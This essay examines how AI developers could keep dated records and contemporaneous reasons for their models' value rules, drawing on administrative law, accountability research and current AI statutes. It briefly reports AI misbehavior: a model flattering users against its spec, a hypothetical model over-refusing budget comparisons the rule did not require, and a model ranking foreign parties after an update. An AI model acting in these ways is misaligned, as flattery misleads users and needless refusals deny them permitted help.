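People who expect to defend a decision may write less about it, make their written reasons sound better, or make a better decision. The table shows how each response might look when managers decide whether their model should say which political party is better.

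| Response | What the managers do | What a critic finds later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing less | They hear about the model's factual errors on a call and approve the refusal without notes. | The rule and its date, but no reason |
| Writing for the file | They agree on the refusal over lunch. Someone then writes a memo that compares four options and recommends it. | A thorough memo that nobody used |
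| Deciding better | They test a milder rule first, and let the model compare the parties' budgets because it does so accurately. | Test results from before the decision, and a rule that changed because of them |

Google's staff mostly wrote less. Emil Michael's memo on Anthropic, completed three days after Hegseth announced the decision, looks more like writing for the file. A team could easily do all three, for example by running honest tests and then leaving the policy manager's worry about the government out of its memo.

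A critic with only the memo would have trouble telling the second response from the third. It helps to ask whether the team's tests ever narrow, delay or defeat a rule that the executives wanted. If they never do, the team is probably running them just to have them on record.

### When expecting to explain improves thinking

Psychologists have studied this problem by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgments. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that expecting to justify a judgment encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know they will have to do so before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about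 how people reached their judgment.

In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, participants read the evidence in a murder case, with the incriminating evidence first for some and last for others. Participants who did not expect to justify their judgment gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it avoided this mistake, but those who found out only after reading the evidence still made it.

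In another 1983 experiment, Tetlock asked students for their views on issues such as capital punishment. Those who expected to explain their views to a liberal gave more liberal answers, and those who expected a conservative listener gave more conservative ones. Only students who did not know the listener's politics thought about the issues in a more complex way.

With Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, Tetlock later varied whether people committed themselves to a position before writing down their thoughts. People who had committed themselves and expected to justify their position produced more arguments for it and conceded less to the other side. Lerner and Tetlock call this defensive bolstering.

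This supports the case for contemporaneous reasons, provided the team knows about the duty before it starts. It also supports Levin's worry about agencies in litigation, because officials whose decision has just lost in court are like people who have already committed themselves. Frequent public criticism could have the same effect on a developer. If managers know that their loudest critics want the model to be neutral, they may conform instead of thinking.

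Even well-timed accountability can make some judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who had to justify their predictions of students' grades relied more on irrelevant details. Itamar Simonson found that year that shoppers who expected to justify their choices were more likely to choose compromise options. A team that writes value rules might similarly settle on "describe both sides" for every dispute, even when one side has the facts wrong, because this rule is the easiest to defend.

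Later work has challenged part of the 1999 account. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who had to answer for their accuracy did better than those who had to answer for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for methods did help people share useful knowledge, and combining the two worked fairly well.

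A developer could apply this by checking its reasons against results, such as whether the refusal preserved users' trust. But a rule based on respect for users' autonomy, unlike a forecast, may never be proved right or wrong by events. Many of the older experiments also involved students who expected a short talk with a stranger, so they are weak evidence about managers who have careers and products to protect and lawsuits to defend against.

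### Does giving reasons slow agencies down?

Administrative lawyers call the slowing of rulemaking "ossification". Thomas McGarity popularized the term in a 1992 article, in which he argued that courts and the White House had made rulemaking so laborious that agencies avoided it. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had already described an example in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). After judges overturned some of its safety standards, the federal agency that regulates cars turned increasingly to recalls, which were easier to defend in court. Mashaw and Harfst thought recalls did much less for safety than standards did.

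*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, looked for a general slowdown in the Interior Department's regulations from 1950 to 1990 and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence that ossification was serious or widespread. Pierce, who wants courts to keep the duty to give reasons, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the Interior Department issues few of the expensive, contested rules that the theory is about.

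Both could be right if most rules are routine and a few important ones take years. Pierce's point about the sample is persuasive, but long proceedings do not prove that the duty to give reasons caused the delay, since contested rules also attract lobbying and need more research. A count of finished rules also omits those an agency never attempted.

A developer could avoid most of the delay by keeping its reasons for minor rules short. The recalls suggest a worse outcome, in which the developer stops writing rules and relies on its graders' habits so that it has no written rule to explain.

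### Cheap justifications

A long, careful memo used to be some evidence of effort, because somebody had to spend days on it. A language model can now write one in minutes for whatever rule the managers have chosen, including rejected alternatives and replies to objections. It could write an equally polished memo for the opposite rule if the managers changed their minds.

A duty to give reasons is supposed to discipline decisions, because an official who cannot find a decent argument for a policy may begin to doubt it. Language models weaken that discipline, since a manager who uses one will rarely run out of arguments. The developer's own model may be a particularly poor check, because if the company trained it on a specification that explains the rule, it may just repeat the published reason.

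Critics should therefore give less weight to how well a company argues and more to facts that a model cannot supply by writing. A dated test that found errors in one comparison out of six is much better evidence than five pages on the importance of accuracy, though someone still has to check that the test took place. Critics could also ask a model to defend the opposite rule. If that defense is just as convincing, the company's memo is weak evidence of why it chose its rule.

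The managers' requests to the model may be more revealing than the memo. A manager who types "give me the best public justification for this refusal" has left a record much like Comstock's promise to find the best rationale. Meeting transcription software, if left on, also makes it harder to avoid a written record by talking instead of writing. Critics can use AI to search thousands of pages for a reason that changed between drafts.

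AI can improve the decision itself if the managers use it early. Asking it for the strongest objections before they vote might prompt the self-criticism that Lerner and Tetlock describe, while asking it for replies to objections after the vote would make defensive bolstering easier.

### Remedies

A company could fix the date of each decision and let a rule take effect only after someone has recorded the reason for it. An outside service could hold a timestamped copy of the record, so that nobody could quietly rewrite it after a scandal. This would stop backdating, but a team could still agree on a rule informally and invent a reason just before the deadline. Telling the team about the requirement when work on a rule begins would help more than handing them a form at the end.

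Retention rules address the deletion of records. In the search case, Google (2025) called the plaintiffs' proposed retention provisions "unnecessary and overbroad". The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires a compliance officer to make sure Google keeps relevant documents about the judgment and any complaints, "regardless of medium or form". The judgment lasts six years and lets government lawyers inspect records and interview staff.

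A developer could set a similar limit by keeping the proposals, test results and discussions behind each value rule, but not every chat in the company. Google's experience suggests that preservation should be automatic, since Lam could not tell what to keep. But staff can still move a conversation elsewhere. One Google employee advised a colleague to use a video call for anything "super sensitive", because chat history could end up in court. So whoever approves a value rule should have to write down the reason, even if the discussion was spoken.

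Adverse inferences give a company a motive to keep the records it is supposed to keep. Critics outside court can draw them too, but only should when a company destroyed records it had a duty to keep or cannot produce records it promised to keep. Otherwise they will punish honest startups that never wrote much down. xAI promised to publish every change to Grok's prompt, so an unexplained gap in that history is fair grounds for suspicion. Donato's approach is a sensible model because he first established that Google had meant to withhold the chats, then let the jurors decide how much the loss mattered.

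Harsh inferences and broad retention both encourage people to write less, so a developer also needs to protect employees who put their doubts in writing. The State Department has had a formal Dissent Channel since 1971, and its rules prohibit retaliation against those who use it. Those rules help only if leaders respect them. When about a thousand diplomats used the channel in 2017 to oppose President Trump's travel ban, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

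Publishing every dissent would make employees more cautious, but keeping every dissent secret would hide some of the best evidence of pretext. A developer could let an outside reviewer read the dissents and require the reviewer to report when a published reason conflicts with what the staff said. In the hypothetical company, an engineer could then write in February that the refusal has more to do with the election than with trust, without expecting a newspaper to print the message. The managers would know that the reviewer would read it before they published their reason in March.

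## Overton Park and the records an AI developer would need

An outside reviewer can check a company's published reason only against material that somebody kept. In the late 1960s, two secretaries of transportation approved a highway through Overton Park in Memphis without explaining why it had to go there, so when residents sued, the judges had no stated reasons to review. The Supreme Court told the trial judge to look at everything that was before the Secretary when he decided. No court would apply this whole-record rule to a private developer, but it is a useful guide to the records a developer would have to keep.

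### A highway through a park

Overton Park covers 342 acres near the center of Memphis, and at the time it held a zoo, a golf course and 170 acres of forest. Highway planners wanted to run six lanes of Interstate 40 through it, which would cut off the zoo and destroy 26 acres. A 1966 law barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding a highway through a public park if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. If none did, the project still had to include all possible planning to limit the harm.

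In April 1968 the Secretary announced that he agreed with local officials about the route. His successor, John Volpe, gave final approval in November 1969. Neither man explained why no other route would work. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government submitted affidavits, written for the lawsuit, to show that the Secretary had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it. Two lower courts ruled for the government based on those affidavits.

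In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall called the affidavits post hoc rationalizations and held that they were not enough. He sent the case back to the trial judge for a review based on the full administrative record. He did not require Volpe to have written formal findings, because no statute in force had required them.

Marshall recognized that the documents alone may not show which considerations mattered, so he allowed the judge to question the officials who took part. If Volpe had published findings with his decision, the challengers would have needed a strong showing of bad faith before officials could be questioned, as the challengers in the census case did. Volpe could still write findings, but the judge would have to view them critically because they would be partly post hoc. Officials who explain a decision when they make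 it are therefore better protected from questioning than those who don't. An AI developer's critics could likewise reasonably ask more of the people behind an unexplained rule.

Justice Hugo Black wanted to send the whole matter directly back to Secretary Volpe. He saw "not one word" to suggest that Volpe had tried to obey Congress, apart from late arguments by the government's lawyers.

### What the trial found

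The government took four months to assemble the record. Judge Bailey Brown then held 25 days of trial and admitted 240 exhibits. Volpe stated in an affidavit and a deposition that he remembered considering other routes, but in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1972), Brown found the evidence "overwhelming" that he had not. No document in the record indicated that Volpe had considered and rejected other routes. Nobody had asked J. D. Braman, the assistant secretary who often advised him on parks, to look into alternatives. Volpe's press release from November 1969 quoted Braman as saying that the route "had previously been determined".

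Brown concluded that Volpe had doubted he had any legal power to change the route, since his predecessor had approved it and the state had already cleared most of the land. Brown did not accuse Volpe of lying, and Volpe may simply have misremembered after two years and a lawsuit. A press release, which was not written as evidence, best showed what Volpe thought in 1969.

Brown sent the matter back to Volpe in January 1972, and the highway never went through the park. Black's approach would have sent the matter back ten months sooner, but Volpe could then have written a careful comparison of routes without anyone learning that he had not made one the first time.

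Even a large record can omit something important. Peter Strauss, a law professor who worked in the Solicitor General's office during *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park*, later spent a week in Memphis studying the case's history. He reports that the Supreme Court never learned of the long political fight over the route, or that the planned ring roads ran largely through Black neighborhoods. When the planning began, Black residents could use parts of the park only on Tuesdays. The people who sued to save the park were mostly defending what was then a white playground, and the case papers contained nothing about race.

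A record reflects the questions the people involved thought to ask. If an AI company consults only supporters of the two largest parties about how its model should compare parties, its files may be complete and still contain nothing about smaller parties.

### What belongs in the record

The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to review the "whole record" without defining it. In 2013 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, offered a definition for ordinary rulemaking. The record should contain public comments, whatever the law requires, and any other material the agency considered. An agency has considered a document if someone with real responsibility for the rule read it to judge whether it mattered, which excludes papers an official merely flipped past in a file drawer. The agency may not leave out a study that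 an official read in this way because it disagreed with the study or did not rely on it.

ACUS distinguishes three collections. The rulemaking record holds everything the agency considered, and the public docket is the version that outsiders can see. The agency sends the third, the administrative record for judicial review, to a court with an index and an official's sworn statement that the record is accurate. ACUS advises agencies to start collecting documents no later than the day they publish a proposal, and to name a custodian to receive them from staff.

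The agency therefore compiles the evidence that challengers can use against it. Courts presume that it did so properly, and a challenger who suspects that the record is incomplete has to rebut that presumption, for example with strong evidence of bad faith or a credible allegation that something is missing.

This is hard to do, as an environmental group found in the Ninth Circuit's *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2024). The Forest Service had twice approved logging around an Oregon lake and twice withdrawn the approval before approving a revised plan in 2020. The group wanted the record to include more than 2,000 pages from the first attempt. The judges refused because the agency had restarted its analysis in 2019 and had included the older documents it used. The ruling is consistent with treating the 2020 approval as a new action, but it also let the agency leave most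 of the project's history out of the case.

### Papers an agency may leave out

Agencies usually omit deliberative papers, such as drafts and recommendations that staff write to help an official decide, from the administrative record. In *Oceana, Inc. v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that such papers are not part of the record, so an agency need not list them. The Ninth Circuit agreed, mainly because judges assess the reasons an agency gave, and staff advice is ordinarily irrelevant to that assessment. Keeping these papers secret also makes it easier for staff to be frank. This exclusion does not cover facts on which the agency relied.

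Judge Marsha Berzon and three colleagues warned that this could reduce judicial review to "a charade". Challengers cannot point to a missing document if they do not know it exists. Berzon described a Nevada case in which a federal land agency had left out six to eight thousand emails without checking them, because it assumed that everything outside its case file was deliberative. The mistake was discovered only because a judge had ordered a list of the withheld documents. Anyone who sues for documents under the Freedom of Information Act normally gets such a list. The panel partly met her objection by adding that judges may order one "in appropriate circumstances".

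Berzon has the better argument, because challengers who suspect pretext need internal papers, as they did in the census case. A developer's record that excluded deliberative papers could show when a reason appeared and how good it was, but would do little to show whether anyone had believed it.

### A record for a value rule

At an AI developer, the people with real responsibility for a rule are those who can propose, change or approve it. Their record should start with the dated text of the rule and its drafts, the options they compared, and the evidence they read, including evidence for options they rejected. It should also include any objections and the replies to them, and name whoever approved the rule. It should identify the reasons that person relied on, not just list every argument in favor.

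An agency's record can mostly end when the agency issues the rule, because the rule's text binds people. Users of an AI model never deal with the text directly, so the developer also has to record how it put the rule into effect, such as by changing a reward, rewriting the instructions to graders or adding example answers. OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's goblins to the Nerdy reward because it still had the training answers and their scores. The record should also cover the tests of the finished model, the decision to release it and any faults the approver knew about. After the release, the developer should add what it discovers about the model's behavior and the date on which someone with authority found out.

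ACUS's definition of "considered" needs some adjustment for companies whose staff use AI to read for them. A manager who asks a model to summarize 10,000 complaints has considered the summary but probably none of the complaints. The record should include the summary, a note of where the complaints are stored, and the manager's request, so that a reviewer can see whether the request was slanted.

### Published specifications as dated records

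Some of this material is already public. OpenAI archives every released version of the Model Spec since the second, dated February 12, 2025, so anyone can compare versions to find out when a sentence appeared. When it set up the archive, OpenAI also said it would not write a blog post about every update.

OpenAI does publish short notes, which list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The notes vary in how much they explain. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the highest level of authority and said it did so to make clear which rules nobody can override in a conversation. In August 2026, it reported adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" but did not say why.

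In its note for October 2025, OpenAI gave users' well-being as the purpose of its expanded guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the assistant. Adam Raine's parents had sued the company two months earlier, but the note does not mention lawsuits. Well-being may well have been the real reason, but the note explains only why the change was a good idea, not why OpenAI made it that autumn.

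The archive also gives only publication dates. These show that OpenAI had settled on a rule by a certain date, but not when it made the decision or when ChatGPT began to follow the rule. OpenAI describes much of the work on the Model Spec as "translation", in which staff turn existing work on behavior and safety into simpler text, so a decision can predate its publication. The models may then take months to follow the published rule.

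Claude's constitution includes Anthropic's explanations for its rules, so each reason is at least as old as the January 2026 text. Some of the rules are older. In December 2025, after a user extracted a long document from a Claude model, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was based on a real text and that the company had trained Claude on it. If Anthropic was already using a rule by then, the January explanation could be the original reason or a better one that somebody thought of later. Earlier drafts would settle this. Anthropic also wrote the explanations partly to teach Claude, and the reason that works best for teaching a model need not be the one that persuaded the company.

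Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, before using it in training. Of these examples, this one has the best timing, because Microsoft did not yet have any model's bad behavior under the code to defend. If Microsoft also publishes the comments it receives, readers can see whether they changed the final version, much as they can with a federal regulation. Some of the draft may describe existing practices, though, and Microsoft would have written its reasons for those after adopting them.

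These documents, like xAI's published prompts, mainly show what a rule said and when. They seldom show who approved a rule, which options the company rejected or who objected.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes something close to a duty to give reasons. Developers of the most computationally intensive models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

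The word "justification" allows post hoc reasons, since a company could change its framework and then spend four weeks composing a defense. The statute also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, which might cover some pretexts. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework could therefore cover a rule against helping to make biological weapons, but would not cover one about comparing political parties.

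New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also concerns severe harms. The bill legislators passed in 2025 required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The New York law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which would help show when a company knew about a danger, but only for severe harms.

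The European Union comes closest to regulating records of value rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their key design choices, the rationale for them, and what they designed the model to optimize for. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a description of the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. When they change their safety framework, they must record when, how and why.

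A refusal to choose between parties could appear on that list of topics. But the code calls for the list without a reason for each item, and a regulator would have to decide whether one refusal is a "key design choice" that needs a rationale. Most of the material also goes to the AI Office rather than the public, so a developer could probably comply fully without telling its users why the model will not pick a party.

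### Two proposals for fuller records

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Nicholas Caputo (2026) proposes extending the administrative record to the AI systems that government agencies use. A "Model and System Dossier" would document each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update amounted to amending the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new procedure. Judges would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had audited their systems properly.

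The idea about updates would be the most useful one for developers. OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people although the Model Spec still discouraged flattery, so a record that tracked only its text would have shown no change. A developer could require a new entry whenever a model's behavior in tests on a listed subject shifts by more than a set amount. An audit can establish that a model follows a rule without revealing why the company wanted the rule, so the dossier would also need the rejected options and the objections to explain the company's reasons.

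In an earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) points out that judges can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the evidence even if they lack the expertise to judge the result. The public is in a similar position with AI companies. Caputo adds that agencies must give their true reasons, which the Chenery rule alone does not ensure.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, draw on English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that starts long before the decision is made and includes its effects. They want organizations that automate decisions about people, such as who gets credit or housing, to keep records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its mistakes. They do not argue that private companies should meet public-sector standards. A model's answer about political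 parties is not a decision about a particular person, so their framework would need some adaptation too.

Cobbe and colleagues describe several ways that records fail. Staff may leave out facts about the organization because they don't realize anyone will need them, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. A company may also, deliberately or not, give readers more material than they can get through. And a partial record can mislead readers about where the fault lies.

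### A sample record

The table shows what the hypothetical company might have written about its rule on political parties if it had kept a record from the start. The last column lists who could read each entry.

| Date | Entry | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | The product manager proposes that the model stop saying which party is better. Users have complained about its verdicts, and an election is due in the fall. | Public |
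| February 9 | The team compares three options: say nothing about parties, describe them without a verdict, or give a verdict on request. | Public |
| February 20 | In interviews, 26 of 40 users who saw the model favor a rival party trusted its other answers less. In a separate test, 12 of 300 comparisons contained an important factual error. | Public, without the test questions |
| February 24 | An engineer objects that the rule has more to do with the election than with trust. The policy manager replies that avoiding a quarrel with the government is one of the reasons. | Outside reviewer; the public learns that someone objected |
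| March 1 | Four managers approve the second option. Their main reason is trust, and a lesser one is to avoid a quarrel with the government. They do not rely on factual errors, which they consider rare. | Public |
| March 3 | Graders receive a new instruction to mark down verdicts. Engineers add 800 example answers. | Public in outline; outside reviewer in full |
| March 20 | The new model withholds a verdict in 97% of tests. It also refuses to compare the parties' budgets in 11%, which the rule does not require. | Public |
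| March 22 | The head of product releases the model and asks for the budget problem to be fixed by May. | Public |
| August 14 | A researcher reports that since the last update the model has been ranking foreign parties. The head of product orders a correction. | Public after the correction |

If critics accuse the company in October of protecting the governing party, it cannot deny that its managers considered the government, because it published that in March. It can point out that this was the lesser reason, and critics can ask the outside reviewer whether the internal messages support that. If a press officer says that the rule is about factual errors, anyone can see from the March 1 entry that the managers did not rely on factual errors. To justify the rule that way, the company would have to run new tests and make a new decision.

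The sentence about errors is easy to leave out, since people rarely write down reasons they did not have. But it probably does the most to prevent post hoc rationalization, because the argument a company uses in a crisis is often one its staff had already considered and thought weak.

If critics find old answers in which the model ranked foreign parties, the company can use the August entry to show that the behavior began with an update and that it corrected the behavior once someone noticed.

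### Cost, secrecy and who may read it

The sample would fit on two pages, and a careful company would do most of the work behind it anyway. Four updates to the Model Spec in a year would produce a manageable number of such records, even if each update changed several rules. Rewards and training data change far more often, so the developer could log those changes automatically and write an explanation only if a change is meant to alter a listed behavior or turns out to have done so.

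Agencies' experience shows how burdensome such records can become. Caputo describes a three-year revision of the national limit on fine particles in the air that drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble, all to change one number. Much of that burden came from the risk of lawsuits, and a developer that faces no judge has less reason to write defensively. If a legislature let courts strike down badly explained rules, the sample record would soon grow much longer.

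A developer may have good reason to keep some entries secret. The details of a reward may be valuable to competitors, and the exact questions in a test can help people get around a refusal. For a rule about biological weapons, even the test results could be dangerous, because they would show which requests get through. California already handles this sensibly by letting a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years.

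ACUS's three collections suggest three levels of access. A custodian outside the team that wrote the rule would hold everything, the public would get a version without the sensitive parts, and a regulator or outside reviewer could ask for the rest. The public version should include the list that Berzon wanted, with the date and type of each withheld document and the reason for withholding it, so that people outside the company know what to ask for. The reviewer also needs some job security, since one whom the company can dismiss at will has a motive to be lenient.

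A company that keeps such a record voluntarily takes a risk that its competitors can avoid. In a lawsuit, the other side could demand the engineer's objection and the policy manager's reply, while a company that settled everything in conversation would have much less to hand over. A legal duty on all large developers would remove that disadvantage. California already requires developers to justify changes to their safety frameworks, and legislators could extend that duty to model specifications.

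In the United States, however, a law that made companies publish their reasons for political rules would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A law that instead made companies keep the record and show it to a confidential reviewer might be more likely to survive, because it would compel less public speech.
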